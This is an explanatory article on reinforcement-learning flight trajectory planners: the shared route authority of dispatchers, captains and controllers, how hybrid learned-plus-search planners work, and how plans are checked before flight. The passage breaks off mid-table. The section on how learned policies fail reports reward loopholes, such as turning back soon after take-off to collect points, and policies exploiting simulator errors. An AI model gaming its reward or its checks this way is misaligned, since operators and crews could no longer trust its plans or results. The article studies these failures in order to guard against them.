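# Reinforcement-learning trajectory planning in aviation: checking plans before flight and revising them in the air

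## What is a learned trajectory planner, and when can it change a flight's route?

A trajectory plan is a sequence of positions, altitudes and times that an aircraft should follow. Its horizontal part is the route. A trajectory planner is a program that proposes such plans. Conventional planners search through possible paths and compare their costs, while learned planners use a model trained on data or simulated flights. The learned planners described here are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and gradually learns to choose actions that lead to high scores.

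An airline or drone operator could use a learned planner to produce a plan that others check before departure, or to replace the remaining part of a plan during the flight. In both cases, several people already share authority over the route.

### One flight, from the dispatch desk to the runway

The plan for a US airline flight, such as one from Pittsburgh to Chicago, starts with a dispatcher, an airline employee on the ground who weighs the weather, the winds and any closed military airspace. Pasha Saleh, a pilot who directs flight operations strategy at Alaska Airlines, told Popular Science in 2021 that a person needs 30 to 40 minutes to build a custom route, so dispatchers often picked a standard one. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026), AI tools now suggest routes to airlines and to the Federal Aviation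 Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, but people at both can decline the suggestions.

Under the FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), the dispatcher and the captain are jointly responsible for preflight planning, for delays and for releasing the flight. Under *Responsibility for dispatch release* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, both must sign the release, and may do so only if they both believe that the flight "can be made with safety". A dispatcher may let someone else sign for a particular flight but may not delegate the authority to dispatch.

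The airline also files the plan with air traffic control, which responds with a clearance. The FAA's *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, part of the agency's manual for pilots, defines a clearance as an authorisation to proceed under specified conditions in controlled airspace, to prevent collisions between known aircraft. Controllers normally clear the filed route and altitude, but they frequently specify others because of traffic. The pilot then accepts or refuses the clearance.

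The captain and dispatcher sign the release to vouch that the aircraft can make the trip safely. The controller issues a clearance to fit the flight in among the other aircraft that air traffic control knows about. The FAA warns pilots that a clearance does not permit them to break a rule, go below a minimum altitude or operate unsafely.

If storms block the filed route while the aircraft waits to depart, controllers can use ready-made alternates called coded departure routes. For example, "PITORDN1" is the code for one from Pittsburgh to Chicago, and a controller can clear a participating crew onto it with those eight characters.

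Once airborne, the crew must fly the clearance. eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* lets a captain depart from it only after obtaining an amended clearance, in an emergency, or in response to an advisory from the on-board collision-avoidance system. Within that rule, a change of route can begin with any of three people:

- The controller can amend the clearance whenever that is necessary to keep aircraft apart. The latest clearance replaces the one before it.
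- The captain can ask for a different clearance, for instance on seeing a storm ahead, and must ask for one if the present clearance would in the captain's opinion endanger the aircraft.
- The dispatcher monitors the flight, sends the crew safety information, and must cancel or redispatch the flight if either of them judges that it cannot continue safely as planned.

A dispatcher's new route needs the captain's agreement and the controller's clearance before the aircraft can turn onto it. In an emergency the captain may act first and tell air traffic control as soon as possible. An FAA legal interpretation (FAA, 2010) confirmed that a dispatcher cannot declare an emergency against the captain's judgement, and may declare one alone only when the dispatcher cannot reach the pilot.

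Near Chicago, the controller may assign headings to space the arrivals, then clears the aircraft for the approach. If the crew cannot see enough of the runway environment at the decision height, they break off the approach, follow a published missed-approach path, and ask for another attempt, a hold, or a clearance to an alternate airport. So the route can change even in the last minutes of a flight. The duties of pilot and controller overlap throughout. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* describes this overlap as intentional, because if one of them fails, the other can often compensate.

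In this arrangement, a planning program's output is only a suggestion until the people responsible adopt it, whether the program uses search or a learned policy. The program's role is harder to define on an uncrewed aircraft, or on any aircraft that changes its own route, because some of those people may be absent or have no time to act.

### Planning, control and collision avoidance

People sometimes say an AI "flies the plane" when they mean that a program picks waypoints. The phrase covers three different tasks, which have very different timescales.

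Planning means deciding where the aircraft should be, and when, over the coming minutes or hours. It includes the dispatcher's work before departure and rerouting around a storm.

Control keeps the aircraft on a path someone has already chosen. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots, describes what happens when a pilot sets a heading of 270 degrees. The automatic system reads the present heading and bank angle, works out the direction and size of the turn, picks a bank angle (usually 30 degrees at most), and sends commands to small motors that move the control surfaces. When the pilot instead couples the autopilot to a programmed route, it steers to each waypoint in turn without evaluating the route. In heading mode it does not follow the programmed route, and it holds the selected heading until the fuel runs out if the pilot does not intervene.

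Collision avoidance takes over when separation has failed. On airliners the task belongs to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, which works independently of controllers on the ground. The FAA booklet on the system explains its central quantity, called tau, which is the distance to the other aircraft divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

tau = range / closure rate

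Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have a tau of 24 seconds. In slides from 2024, the FAA gave thresholds of 20 to 48 seconds for a traffic advisory, which helps the crew look for the intruder, and 15 to 35 seconds for a resolution advisory, which recommends a vertical manoeuvre. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate so that one crew does not climb into the other's path. Pilots should follow a resolution advisory at once, even against their clearance, unless doing so would endanger the flight or they definitely have the other aircraft in sight and can keep clear of it. They then return to the cleared altitude. FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation describes TCAS II as a "last-resort" system that backs up visual avoidance, right-of-way rules and air traffic control.

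TCAS II does not take the flight's destination into account or plan a way around weather, and an autopilot can follow a route precisely even if the route is bad. Developers could apply reinforcement learning to planning, control or collision avoidance, but success at one would be little evidence of success at another, because the time limits and the consequences of a mistake differ so much. The learned planners discussed below plan the trajectory, leave control to the autopilot or the crew, and do not replace TCAS.

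### Reinforcement learning, on the way to Chicago

To train a planner for the Pittsburgh flight, developers first describe the problem as a series of decisions. At each step, the program receives a state, which is the information it may use. The state consists of the aircraft's position, the destination, the wind and temperature, and perhaps the weight and remaining fuel. The program then outputs an action, such as the next waypoint.

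A simulator then combines a model of the aircraft's performance with weather data to move the simulated aircraft to the new waypoint and calculate the fuel burned on the way. The program also receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Developers might subtract points for fuel and for flying near a storm, and add points for progress towards Chicago. The new position becomes part of the next state, and the cycle repeats until the simulated flight ends.

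The rule that turns a state into an action is the policy. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. If s is the state, a the action and θ the parameters, then the policy is

a = π_θ(s)

and training looks for the θ that gives the highest average total reward,

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

over a great many simulated flights of n steps each.

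A learned planner is trained on the total for the whole flight. Suppose, with invented figures, that the direct first leg out of Pittsburgh burns 800 kg of fuel but leaves the aircraft facing a storm, and that going around the storm burns another 1,500 kg. A first leg further north burns 950 kg, but the rest of the trip then needs only 1,150 kg. A program that judged each leg separately would go direct and burn 2,300 kg in all. A planner trained on the total would favour the northern route, which burns 2,100 kg, because simulated flights that began that way ended with better scores.

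The reward penalizes the policy for entering closed airspace but does not forbid it, so a large enough saving elsewhere in the sum can outweigh the penalty. A high total reward therefore does not prove that a plan is safe or stays within every limit.

Developers normally freeze the policy when training ends, so its parameters no longer change and it does not experiment with a real aircraft. Most of the computing happens during training. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Search for Flight Trajectory Planning* (Luise and Lombardi, 2025), a training run took up to ten hours, while the finished policy produced a draft route in about 1.5 seconds.

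A policy whose parameters are frozen before flight can still revise the route in the air. If the wind changes, the state changes, and the same policy may choose different waypoints. A policy that kept adjusting its parameters during flight would be much harder to check, because the function being tested would keep changing.

"Offline" also has two meanings. Here it means that someone checks the finished plan before the aircraft flies it. In machine learning, "offline reinforcement learning" means training from recorded data without letting the program try out new actions. The two are independent, so a planner trained in a simulator can produce plans for checking before departure, and one trained on recorded flights could, in principle, revise routes in the air.

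### The two modes side by side

Plan verification checks a finished plan against stated constraints before the aircraft flies it. In-flight revision replaces the rest of the plan while the aircraft is flying it. For example, Luise and Lombardi describe a crew that wants several possible routes to the nearest airports because a passenger has fallen critically ill.

Planning before flight and revising the plan in the air both need a plan checker, a program or procedure separate from the planner that accepts or rejects each proposal. In-flight revision also needs a constraint monitor, which tests whether the aircraft, the plan and the planner's inputs still meet stated limits. The aircraft follows the last plan that passed the check, called the committed plan, until another passes. If the committed plan becomes unsafe, the aircraft switches to a backup manoeuvre, a simple action that engineers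 verified beforehand, such as a turn back or a holding pattern.

| | Plan verification before execution | In-flight revision |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Until departure, which the airline can delay | Until the aircraft reaches the hazard or the last point where it can turn onto a new route |
| Information available | Forecasts, the filed plan, expected weight and expected traffic | Actual position and fuel, newer weather and traffic data, though some of it may be late, missing or wrong |
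| Who checks | A plan checker, then the dispatcher and captain; air traffic control clears the route | An automatic plan checker and constraint monitor; the crew and controller too, where they are present and have time |
| What happens on rejection | The planner tries again, the dispatcher uses a conventional plan, or the flight waits | The aircraft stays on its committed plan while that is safe, and otherwise flies the backup manoeuvre |
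| What happens on error, when a bad plan passes | The aircraft departs with a flaw that the crew, dispatcher or controller may still find on the way | The aircraft may start flying the flaw at once, with less time for a monitor or a person to catch it |

A computer on the ground can do in-flight revision. If a planner in the airline's operations centre sends a new route to the Chicago flight over Ohio, that is in-flight revision, even if a dispatcher reads the route first, because the deadline still depends on the aircraft's movement.

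A route can also be prepared before flight and chosen in the air. PITORDN1 existed before the storms formed, and the FAA revises its coded routes every 56 days, so the controller on the day only has to choose among routes that others have already worked out. An operator could use a learned planner the same way, computing several alternates before departure, checking each one and storing those that pass. In the air, the crew or an on-board monitor would then only have to decide whether a stored plan still fits the aircraft's position, its fuel, the weather and the traffic. They would still have limited time to decide, and a plan that passed its check at the gate may fail it an hour later.

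## How does a reinforcement-learning planner produce a route?

Some learned planners output the whole route, while others produce a rough one and leave the details to a conventional search program. Luise and Lombardi took the second approach, combining a small neural network with a search program from Airbus, and published enough detail for a reader to follow a route from input to result.

### From one waypoint to the next

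At each step the network receives the direction and distance to the destination, along with the wind speed, wind direction and temperature at the aircraft's present position. The program first rotates the map so that every trip runs straight up the page. A trip from Pittsburgh to Chicago and one from Rome to Paris then give the network similar inputs, so training on one helps with the other. The published formula rotates the destination but leaves the wind in its original compass direction. If the code does the same, the network's inputs don't distinguish a headwind from a tailwind.

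The network outputs two numbers between −1 and 1. The program scales them to the length of the trip, undoes the rotation and adds the result to the present position to get the next waypoint, which becomes the next input. Each route has five waypoints including the origin and the destination, so the network chooses three. During training the last step may miss the destination, but in use the program always puts the true destination at the end.

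The network ignores altitude. Luise and Lombardi argue that altitude shifts the horizontal route by less than the width of the strip that the search already explores. Ignoring altitude also means they don't have to retrain the network whenever regulators impose an altitude profile.

### Why fuel alone would reward standing still

The aim is to burn little fuel, so the obvious reward is the fuel burned with a minus sign in front. But a policy could then get the best score by keeping the simulated aircraft where it is. Luise and Lombardi therefore multiplied the fuel for each step, F, by a factor that grows as the step turns away from the destination:

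reward = −(1 − V)^γ × F

They set the exponent γ to 2 after trying several values. V measures how directly the step heads for the destination, and their definition amounts to

V = |cos α| − λ

where α is the angle between the step and the straight line to the destination. The small constant λ keeps V below 1, so fuel still counts on a perfectly direct step.

This strongly favours straight lines. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.01 and a step burns 400 kg of fuel. The penalty is 0.04 points if the step heads straight for the destination, 8.3 points if it is 30 degrees off, and 104 points if it is 60 degrees off. Even if a tailwind cut the fuel burned on the 30-degree step to 300 kg, the penalty would be 6.2 points, far more than for the straight step.

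The formula also has two flaws. A very short step burns almost no fuel, so it receives almost no penalty whichever way it points. And because V ignores the sign of the cosine, a step directly away from Chicago scores as well as a step directly towards it. An extra reward at the end of the trip has to correct both flaws. It subtracts points in proportion to how far the last step ends from the destination, and adds points if that distance is within a set threshold. Luise and Lombardi treated this end reward as optional, and their search for the best settings selected it.

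They trained the network on 16,000 random trips between points in a rectangle that stretches from Finland to the Canary Islands. The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). During training the policy does not always output the same move for a given state. It draws moves from a probability distribution, which lets it try variations. A second network, the critic, predicts the total reward still to come. When a move turns out better than the critic predicted, PPO makes that move more probable, and when it turns out worse, less probable. PPO also limits each update. It compares the new probability of a move with the old one,

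r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

and with the limit at 0.2, as here, an update gains nothing by pushing r above 1.2 or below 0.8. This prevents a few lucky flights from changing the whole policy at once.

### The corridor and the search inside it

The search program covers the space between the two airports with a grid. By default, the grid has 41 points along the route and 11 across it, according to the program's documentation, Airbus' *hub.domain.flight_planning.domain*. It can also have several altitude levels. Each move takes the aircraft to the next row, where it can stay in the same column or shift by one, and stay at the same level or shift by one, so there are at most nine possible moves from any point. The program estimates the fuel for each move with an aircraft performance model, which takes a lot of computing time.

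The search method, A*, decides which point to explore next by adding the fuel burned so far to an estimate of the fuel still needed. If that estimate never exceeds the true figure, A* is certain to find the path on the grid that burns the least fuel. The documentation describes the program's estimates as "not admissible", meaning they can be too high. The full search is therefore only near-optimal, and a route within 1% of its fuel burn may not be within 1% of the best route's.

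The program uses the network's sketch to remove part of this grid. It joins the five waypoints with lines and marks points too far to either side as unreachable. A* then searches the remaining corridor. In a test on trips of 450 km and 1,200 km, with a grid 11 points across, fuel burn stopped improving once the corridor was five points wide. Luise and Lombardi recommend a corridor just under half the width of the grid. If the corridor is wide enough to cover the whole grid, the search is the same as it would be without the network.

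The search builds the final route entirely from grid points, and the network's own waypoints need not appear in it. A poor sketch from the network can therefore confine the search to a strip where every route burns more fuel, but it cannot add a turn or climb that the grid forbids. This is the main safety argument for the hybrid design, and it covers only the limits built into the grid. Luise and Lombardi's planner treats the leg between two waypoints as a great circle, the shortest path over the Earth's surface, without adjusting for storms or obstacles. A separate plan checker would have to catch a route that crosses either.

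### Half the computing time, with nearly the same fuel

Luise and Lombardi ran the hybrid planner and the full search on the same random trips. The table gives average computing times for trips of 300 to 400 km on a grid 11 points across, with ten trips for each grid size.

| Grid points along the route | Full search | Network and corridor search |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.8 s | 3.0 s |
| 16 | 4.3 s | 5.2 s |
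| 21 | 13.7 s | 7.0 s |
| 31 | 66.6 s | 29.9 s |
| 41 | 145.8 s | 69.1 s |

On small grids the hybrid is slower than the full search, because the network takes more time to sketch a route than the corridor saves. The hybrid becomes faster when the route has 21 points, and at 41, the program's default, it takes a little under half the time.

With 21 or more points across the route, the hybrid was 3% to 8% slower than the full search. A route can shift by only one column per row, so it can never reach many of the outer points, and blocking them saves no work. With the usual 11 columns spread further apart, the hybrid still cut the time by up to 60%.

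Fuel burn was usually identical to that of the full search's routes or within 1% of it. On five longer trips, of 700 to 800 km, four routes burned the same amount of fuel as the full search's routes, and the fifth burned 0.16 kg more out of 2,410 kg. The slowest of these searches took just under 10 minutes, down from 24, still a long wait for a crew that needs a diversion route.

These are small samples from a single desktop computer, and times varied widely between trips. At 41 points, the full search averaged 145.8 seconds with a standard deviation of 79. The planner treated the weather as known exactly, which Luise and Lombardi call unrealistic for real use. They also describe the test trips as starting anywhere on Earth in one passage and as running between European airports in another. This matters because they trained the network only on Europe.

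The hybrid was compared only with the full search, so it is unclear how much the network contributes. A corridor of the same width around the great circle would need no training, but this was not tested. On 300 km trips, with a reward that so heavily favours straight lines, it might often be nearly the same as the network's corridor.

Search can also become faster without learning. Researchers at the Zuse Institute Berlin find a path on a coarse grid and then refine it as a smooth curve. As the required accuracy rises, computing time grows far more slowly than in a search on the grid alone. For drones, *Adaptive Long-range UAV Flight Planning using Monte Carlo Search Trees* (2026) describes a planner that simulates many possible continuations of a flight and concentrates on the promising ones. It produces a usable plan early and improves it while time remains. In simulation, it replanned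 around large new hazards within a fixed computing budget. Luise and Lombardi's results show that a learned sketch can speed up one search program, but not whether it beats these alternatives.

### Planners whose output is the route

An earlier planner used no search. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), two of them from Boeing, trained a policy to steer an uncrewed aircraft around another aircraft and back to its original route. The policy's input is eight numbers: the speed and heading of each aircraft, and the distance and bearing from the uncrewed aircraft to the other aircraft and to the point where it should rejoin its route. Training took about a million encounters in a simple two-dimensional simulator, or roughly three years of simulated flying.

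The policy outputs steering commands, so a program turns them into a plan. It feeds the current state to the policy, applies the command in the simple simulator, reads the new state and repeats. Every 20 rounds, or 20 seconds of flight, it records a waypoint. After 19 waypoints it adds one from the original route, which completes a plan for the next 400 seconds. The calculation takes less than 60 milliseconds.

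In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the policy avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the two aircraft had started too close together. The test was also easier because the other aircraft never reacted and the policy received exact positions. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the system needs an added safety layer. A waypoint plan makes this layer easier to add, because a person or program can inspect the whole path before the aircraft follows it.

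Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Sampling-Based Aircraft Path Planning with Soft Actor-Critic*, built a direct planner for arrivals at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The policy's only input is the aircraft's position, and its output is a displacement of up to 50 km, which sets the next waypoint. The program repeats this until the route reaches the runway. The reward subtracts a weighted sum of fuel and noise over populated areas,

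cost = λ × noise + (1 − λ) × fuel

where λ is now the weight on noise. It also subtracts 1 for leaving the airspace or approaching the runway from a forbidden angle, and adds 5 for a successful approach.

The policy was compared with Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the lowest-cost path through a grid, on routes from 36 points around the edge of the airspace. With equal weights on noise and fuel, the policy's routes had an average cost of 40.2, against 39.2 for Dijkstra's on a grid of 8 km cells. Dijkstra's routes had a lower cost at every weighting tested. However, 8 km was the best of seven cell sizes, and on each of the other six, Dijkstra's routes had a higher cost than the policy's.

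The policy beat Dijkstra's algorithm only when Groot and colleagues drew 25 routes at random from its probability distribution, calculated the cost of each and kept the one with the lowest cost. When noise had most of the weight in the cost, this lowered the policy's result from 30.5 to 25.8, compared with 30.0 for Dijkstra's routes. Trying many routes and keeping the best is a simple kind of search, so in this study too the learned policy did best with a search stage added.

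Speed is the strongest argument for direct planners. Groot and colleagues' policy took about a thousandth of a second to produce a route, roughly a seventh of the time Dijkstra needed on the 8 km grid. But a direct planner has to learn which moves are feasible, whereas a grid search rules out forbidden moves from the start. The direct planner may learn only that such moves usually score badly. The planner in *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) outputs a drone's path as a chain of smooth curves that an autopilot can follow, and the part of its policy that learns to keep the path feasible sometimes behaves irregularly.

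Search planners are also easier to change than direct planners, whose policies must be retrained to account for a new cost. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026) uses Flightkeys, a flight-planning platform that relies on grid searches such as Dijkstra's and A*. To avoid contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft, the team added a forecast contrail cost to the sum that the search minimises.

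### How a learned policy fails

A policy can score well by behaving in ways its designers did not want. Alvarez, Brittain and Young (2024), in *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management*, trained policies to divert simulated electric air taxis around New York City when batteries ran low or hazards blocked the way. An aircraft earned 1 point for reaching its destination and 0.5 for landing safely elsewhere. Returning to its departure point earned 0.5 only if the aircraft lacked the energy or a clear path to continue; otherwise it lost points. Without that condition, a policy could earn 0.5 simply by turning back soon after take-off.

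Other loopholes come from the shape of a formula. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026), the term that keeps aircraft near their assigned route is

r = exp(−(d/λ)²) − 1

where d is the distance from the centre of the route and λ, here, is a scaling distance. The term is zero on the centreline. At a tenth of λ it is about −0.01, so small deviations cost almost nothing, as its designers intended. At three times λ it has almost reached its minimum of −1, and straying further adds almost no penalty. Another term has to discourage an aircraft that is already far off its route from going further.

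Safety scores can have the same weakness. *Intelligent Flight Procedure Design* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to place the waypoints of departure routes. Each segment scores 3 for safety if no obstacles lie near it, and 0 if an obstacle forces the aircraft to climb more steeply than the standard minimum gradient. The reward combines this score with others for simplicity and noise. Depending on the weights, low noise and a direct path could make up for a poor safety score.

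A standard training setting can change the routes. Groot and colleagues' policy averaged 5.3 turns per route, compared with 11.7 for Dijkstra's algorithm, and was worse at steering around small towns. They suspect the cause is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. At their setting of 0.995, the 5 points for a successful approach are worth about 4.88 after five steps and 4.71 after twelve, so a policy that takes a few long steps scores slightly better, even though long steps were not a goal in themselves.

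Developers can avoid writing a reward by training a planner on past flights. Bastas (2022), in *Trajectory Planning for Conflict-free Trajectories*, trained models to imitate recorded trajectories, reasoning that these already reflect the preferences of airlines and controllers. However, the records may show that a controller turned an aircraft, but not what the controller saw beforehand or where the aircraft would have gone otherwise.

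Policies can also fail in situations they were not trained on. In *Reviews and Responses for Sampling-Based Aircraft Path Planning with Soft Actor-Critic*, a reviewer objected that Groot and colleagues' policy was overfitted to one airspace, because its only input is position. Groot and colleagues replied that a different environment would require retraining, and that the network might have learned to interpolate between the positions it trained on. The drone planner with the curved paths solved some hand-drawn maps unlike those in its training, so unfamiliar situations do not always cause failure, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will.

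A high average success rate can hide poor performance in difficult conditions. In *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026), a simulated landing policy succeeded in 96.7% of all attempts, but its success rate was 98.8% in calm conditions and 88.1% in the harshest weather. Random testing may also miss the worst cases. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026), Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues trained a second network to find disturbances, within physical limits, that would disrupt a simulated landing controller. In preliminary experiments, this network exposed weaknesses that random disturbances had not revealed. Landing a spacecraft differs from planning a route, but developers of route planners also rely heavily on random simulated trips.

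Sometimes the policy never learns the right behaviour, or learns it and then loses it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Weather Avoidance Based on Maximum Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, describe a failure of exploration in conventional training for rerouting aircraft around storms, in which the program does not try enough different manoeuvres to discover good ones. Alvarez and colleagues saw "catastrophic forgetting", in which a policy loses an old skill while learning a new one, when they extended an energy-management task to include areas where aircraft could lose control. They responded by doubling the store of past experience used in training, from 4 million to 8 million simulation steps.

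Their finished policies still performed well. After training on 266 million hours of simulated flight, the better one brought 95% of aircraft to a landing site, compared with 76% for a rule-based planner. But some of its detours had odd shapes that Alvarez and colleagues thought might be unsuitable for real operations.

All these policies learn from a simulator, including its errors. Osipychev and colleagues found that sending their policy's commands straight to the aircraft's controller caused oscillations, because the real aircraft did not move like the simulated one. They trained with gentler turns than the aircraft could make, and gave the autopilot waypoints with arrival times so that it could correct for the difference in motion. Weather forecasts also become less accurate further ahead. For a learned airship planner, *Stratospheric airship trajectory planning via temporal perception*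 (2025) found that looking four hours ahead worked best, because beyond that the accumulated forecast error outweighed the benefit of planning further.

Modelling errors affect search programs too. Groot and colleagues' Dijkstra routes got worse on the finest grid, scoring 47.7 with 1 km cells against 39.3 with 8 km cells, where lower is better, because the grid did not account for how aircraft turn or how noise spreads beyond a single cell. But a search program is much easier to correct. Once the model is fixed, an operator can rerun the search in seconds or minutes, while a policy may need hours of retraining.

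## How is a finished plan checked before it is flown?

Reward loopholes, forgotten skills and simulator errors can harm an aircraft only through the plans the policy produces. A checker can therefore ignore the policy and examine only the plan for one flight. This takes much less work than proving that the policy would never propose a bad plan, whatever the destination, wind or weight.

### One plan or every possible plan

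Engineers can try to verify the network itself by calculating guaranteed limits on its output over a whole range of inputs. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) report that verification tools scale to a few hundred neurons, while the planners they wanted to verify often contain millions. Using a smaller network helps only partly, because the tools must calculate limits for every step of a flight, and those limits widen along the way. For a planner with 756 neurons, the calculated range of positions grew without bound even though the actual paths stayed bounded. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2026) is still a case study, on centimetre-scale gliders shaped like winged seeds.

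*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robots' behaviour, compares safety checks by how many cases one result covers. A proof about the vehicle's dynamics can cover every path those dynamics allow. A reachability check calculates where the vehicle could go while following a plan, and it covers only the plans that someone has analysed.

Conventional planners have the same problem. *Stratway*, by Hagen, Butler and Maddalon, describes a NASA program that looks for long-term solutions to conflicts between aircraft. Because the program uses rules of thumb to search an enormous space, the team split it into modules that they could verify separately, which let them make much stronger claims about safety.

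A plan checker takes this separation further, but it has to run again for every plan. Its result also depends on its rules and data. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a plan can pass while relying on incomplete conditions or outdated observations.

### From the input data to a simulated flight

Quick tests should come first, so that the checker does not spend minutes simulating a plan whose times are out of order. *AURORA* (2026), a framework for simulating drones and road vehicles together, starts with quick structural checks and then checks requirements on the whole trajectory.

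For the flight from Pittsburgh to Chicago, the checker starts with the data. The waypoints must form one connected path with increasing times. The weather file, the airspace map and the aircraft's weight must be current. The checker should load all three from their original sources, because an error in a file it shares with the planner would affect both programs in the same way.

The declared equipment must also fit the plan. Eurocontrol, which manages Europe's air traffic network, runs a central system that checks flight plans, and its *OI 25 004* lists the cross-checks. For example, the code W means that an aircraft may fly between 29,000 and 41,000 feet with reduced vertical spacing. When an operator enters this code, the system checks that the message also includes the aircraft's registration.

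The next test is whether this aircraft can fly the plan at its expected weight. It must be able to reach each altitude in time and hold the planned speed there. Turns need particular care, because a list of waypoints has sharp corners. The radius of a level turn is

r = v² / (g × tan φ)

where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. At 450 knots and 30 degrees of bank, the radius is about 5.1 nautical miles. To turn through 90 degrees, the aircraft must start turning about 5 miles before the waypoint, and it passes about 2.1 miles inside the corner. A checker that tests only the straight lines between waypoints is testing a path that the aircraft will not fly.

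The data needed for a performance check are becoming easier to obtain. Eurocontrol requires new electronic flight plans for commercial air transport to include the estimated take-off mass, the performance profile and the speed schedule.

The fuel check adds up what the aircraft needs and compares it with what is in the tanks. US rules for domestic airline flights require enough to reach the destination, then the most distant alternate airport if the flight needs one, and then to fly for 45 minutes at normal cruising consumption. Suppose the northern route to Chicago burns 2,100 kg, the leg to the alternate 600 kg, and cruising 2,400 kg an hour. The flight then needs

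2,100 + 600 + 1,800 = 4,500 kg

With 4,550 kg of fuel on board, the plan passes. If stronger headwinds raise the trip fuel by 5%, the requirement becomes 4,605 kg and the plan fails. The checker should therefore repeat the calculation with less favourable winds.

The checker then compares the route with terrain, obstacles and airspace rules. Europe publishes its route restrictions in a shared Route Availability Document, updated with each cycle of aeronautical data. *ENR 1.10 Flight planning* (2026), from Albania's air navigation provider Albcontrol, forbids operators from filing plans through Albanian airspace that break these restrictions. A central system checks the plan for every civil instrument flight in its zone against the document.

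Eurocontrol staff handle only about 1% of these plans by hand and reject half of those, or roughly 190 a day when traffic reaches its maximum of 38,000 flights, according to undated slides from the agency. Under Eurocontrol's *OI 25 080* (2025), staff ignore an error if one of the system's own adjustments pushed the calculated profile into airspace with no route. But if the profile drops below a route's minimum level, they may not replace the route with a direct leg, because the minimum might be there to clear terrain. A checker for learned plans also needs to distinguish errors that staff may override from errors they may not.

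*AURORA* compares each drone route with a grid of obstacle heights and corrects waypoints that fail. An automatic correction produces a new plan, so that plan should go through all the checks again.

The weather check must use the forecast for the time when the aircraft will reach each point. Testing the plan against several forecasts shows whether passing depends on one of them being exactly right. SESAR 3 JU's *QWIRTTA final technical report* (2026), from a European research programme, describes a way to measure, before take-off, how uncertainty in local forecasts affects the separation of drone flights. The project simulated traffic over Ljubljana and Norrköping and calculated probability distributions for its performance measures instead of single values.

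Whether a plan keeps an aircraft separated from traffic also depends on the plans of other flights. Under the usual definition, given by Karr and Vivona in *Conflict Detection Using Variable Four-Dimensional Uncertainty Bounds to Control Missed Alerts*, two aircraft lose separation when the horizontal distance between them is below one minimum and the vertical distance is below another at the same time. A service that compares every pair among 32 flights must test 496 pairs.

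Checking an airliner's plan for conflicts with other traffic achieves little before departure, because delays and winds will change everyone's positions and controllers will separate the traffic anyway. The check matters more for drones flown beyond the pilot's sight. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) requires drone operators to request authorisation before each flight in designated airspace called U-space. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA has proposed that drone operators in controlled airspace use "deconfliction and conformance monitoring services". *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the final rule was still under federal review in early December 2026.

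Last, the checker flies the whole plan in a simulator, with a model of the autopilot following the waypoints. This should not be the simulator used to train the planner, because a policy that learned to exploit an error there would benefit from the same error during the check. Wan and colleagues describe this effect in robotics, where a policy looks better than it is if a simulated run succeeds but the real robot would fail. An independent simulator needs its own aircraft model and weather data.

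The checker can repeat the simulated flight with different winds, weights and departure times, but random repeats often miss rare failures. Nath and colleagues simulated one drone plan a million times and found seven collisions. At that rate, a checker that ran 1,000 simulations would find no collisions 99.3% of the time. It would need about 430,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

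### What happens between the points

Most of these tests examine separate points along the plan, so the aircraft can break a limit between two points that both pass. Elango, Luo and colleagues (2024) write in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction* that trajectory optimisation methods "invariably" have the same weakness when they impose limits only at separate points.

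Suppose the Chicago flight cruises at 450 knots, or 7.5 nautical miles a minute, and must stay at least 5 miles from the centre of a storm. The checker tests the planned position at one-minute intervals along the route and finds that every point is at least 5 miles away.

Let d be the shortest distance from the storm's centre to the straight leg between two neighbouring points. If the closest place is at one end of the leg, d is at least 5 miles, because that end passed the test. Otherwise the closest place divides the leg into two parts, of lengths a and b, with a + b = 7.5. By Pythagoras, the ends of the leg are √(d² + a²) and √(d² + b²) from the centre. The shorter part, say a, is at most 3.75 miles. Its end passed the test, so

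5² ≤ d² + a² ≤ d² + 3.75²

and therefore

d ≥ √(5² − 3.75²) = 3.3 miles

The worst case is a leg that passes the storm with both ends exactly 5 miles from the centre. Every tested point is acceptable, but between them the aircraft flies 1.7 miles closer to the centre than the limit allows. With points 10 seconds apart, each leg is 1.25 miles long and the aircraft can come no closer than √(5² − 0.625²) = 4.96 miles.

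Adding a margin to the distance required at each point can solve this problem. By the same algebra, points a minute apart must be at least √(5² + 3.75²) = 6.25 miles from the storm for the whole leg to stay at least 5 miles away. That formula covers only straight legs. On a curved path, the cautious assumption is that the aircraft flies towards the storm for half the interval and back for the other half, so the required distance is 5 miles plus half the distance flown between points.

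| Time between points | Closest a straight leg can pass if all points are 5 miles away | Required distance at the points, straight legs | Required distance at the points, any path up to 450 knots |
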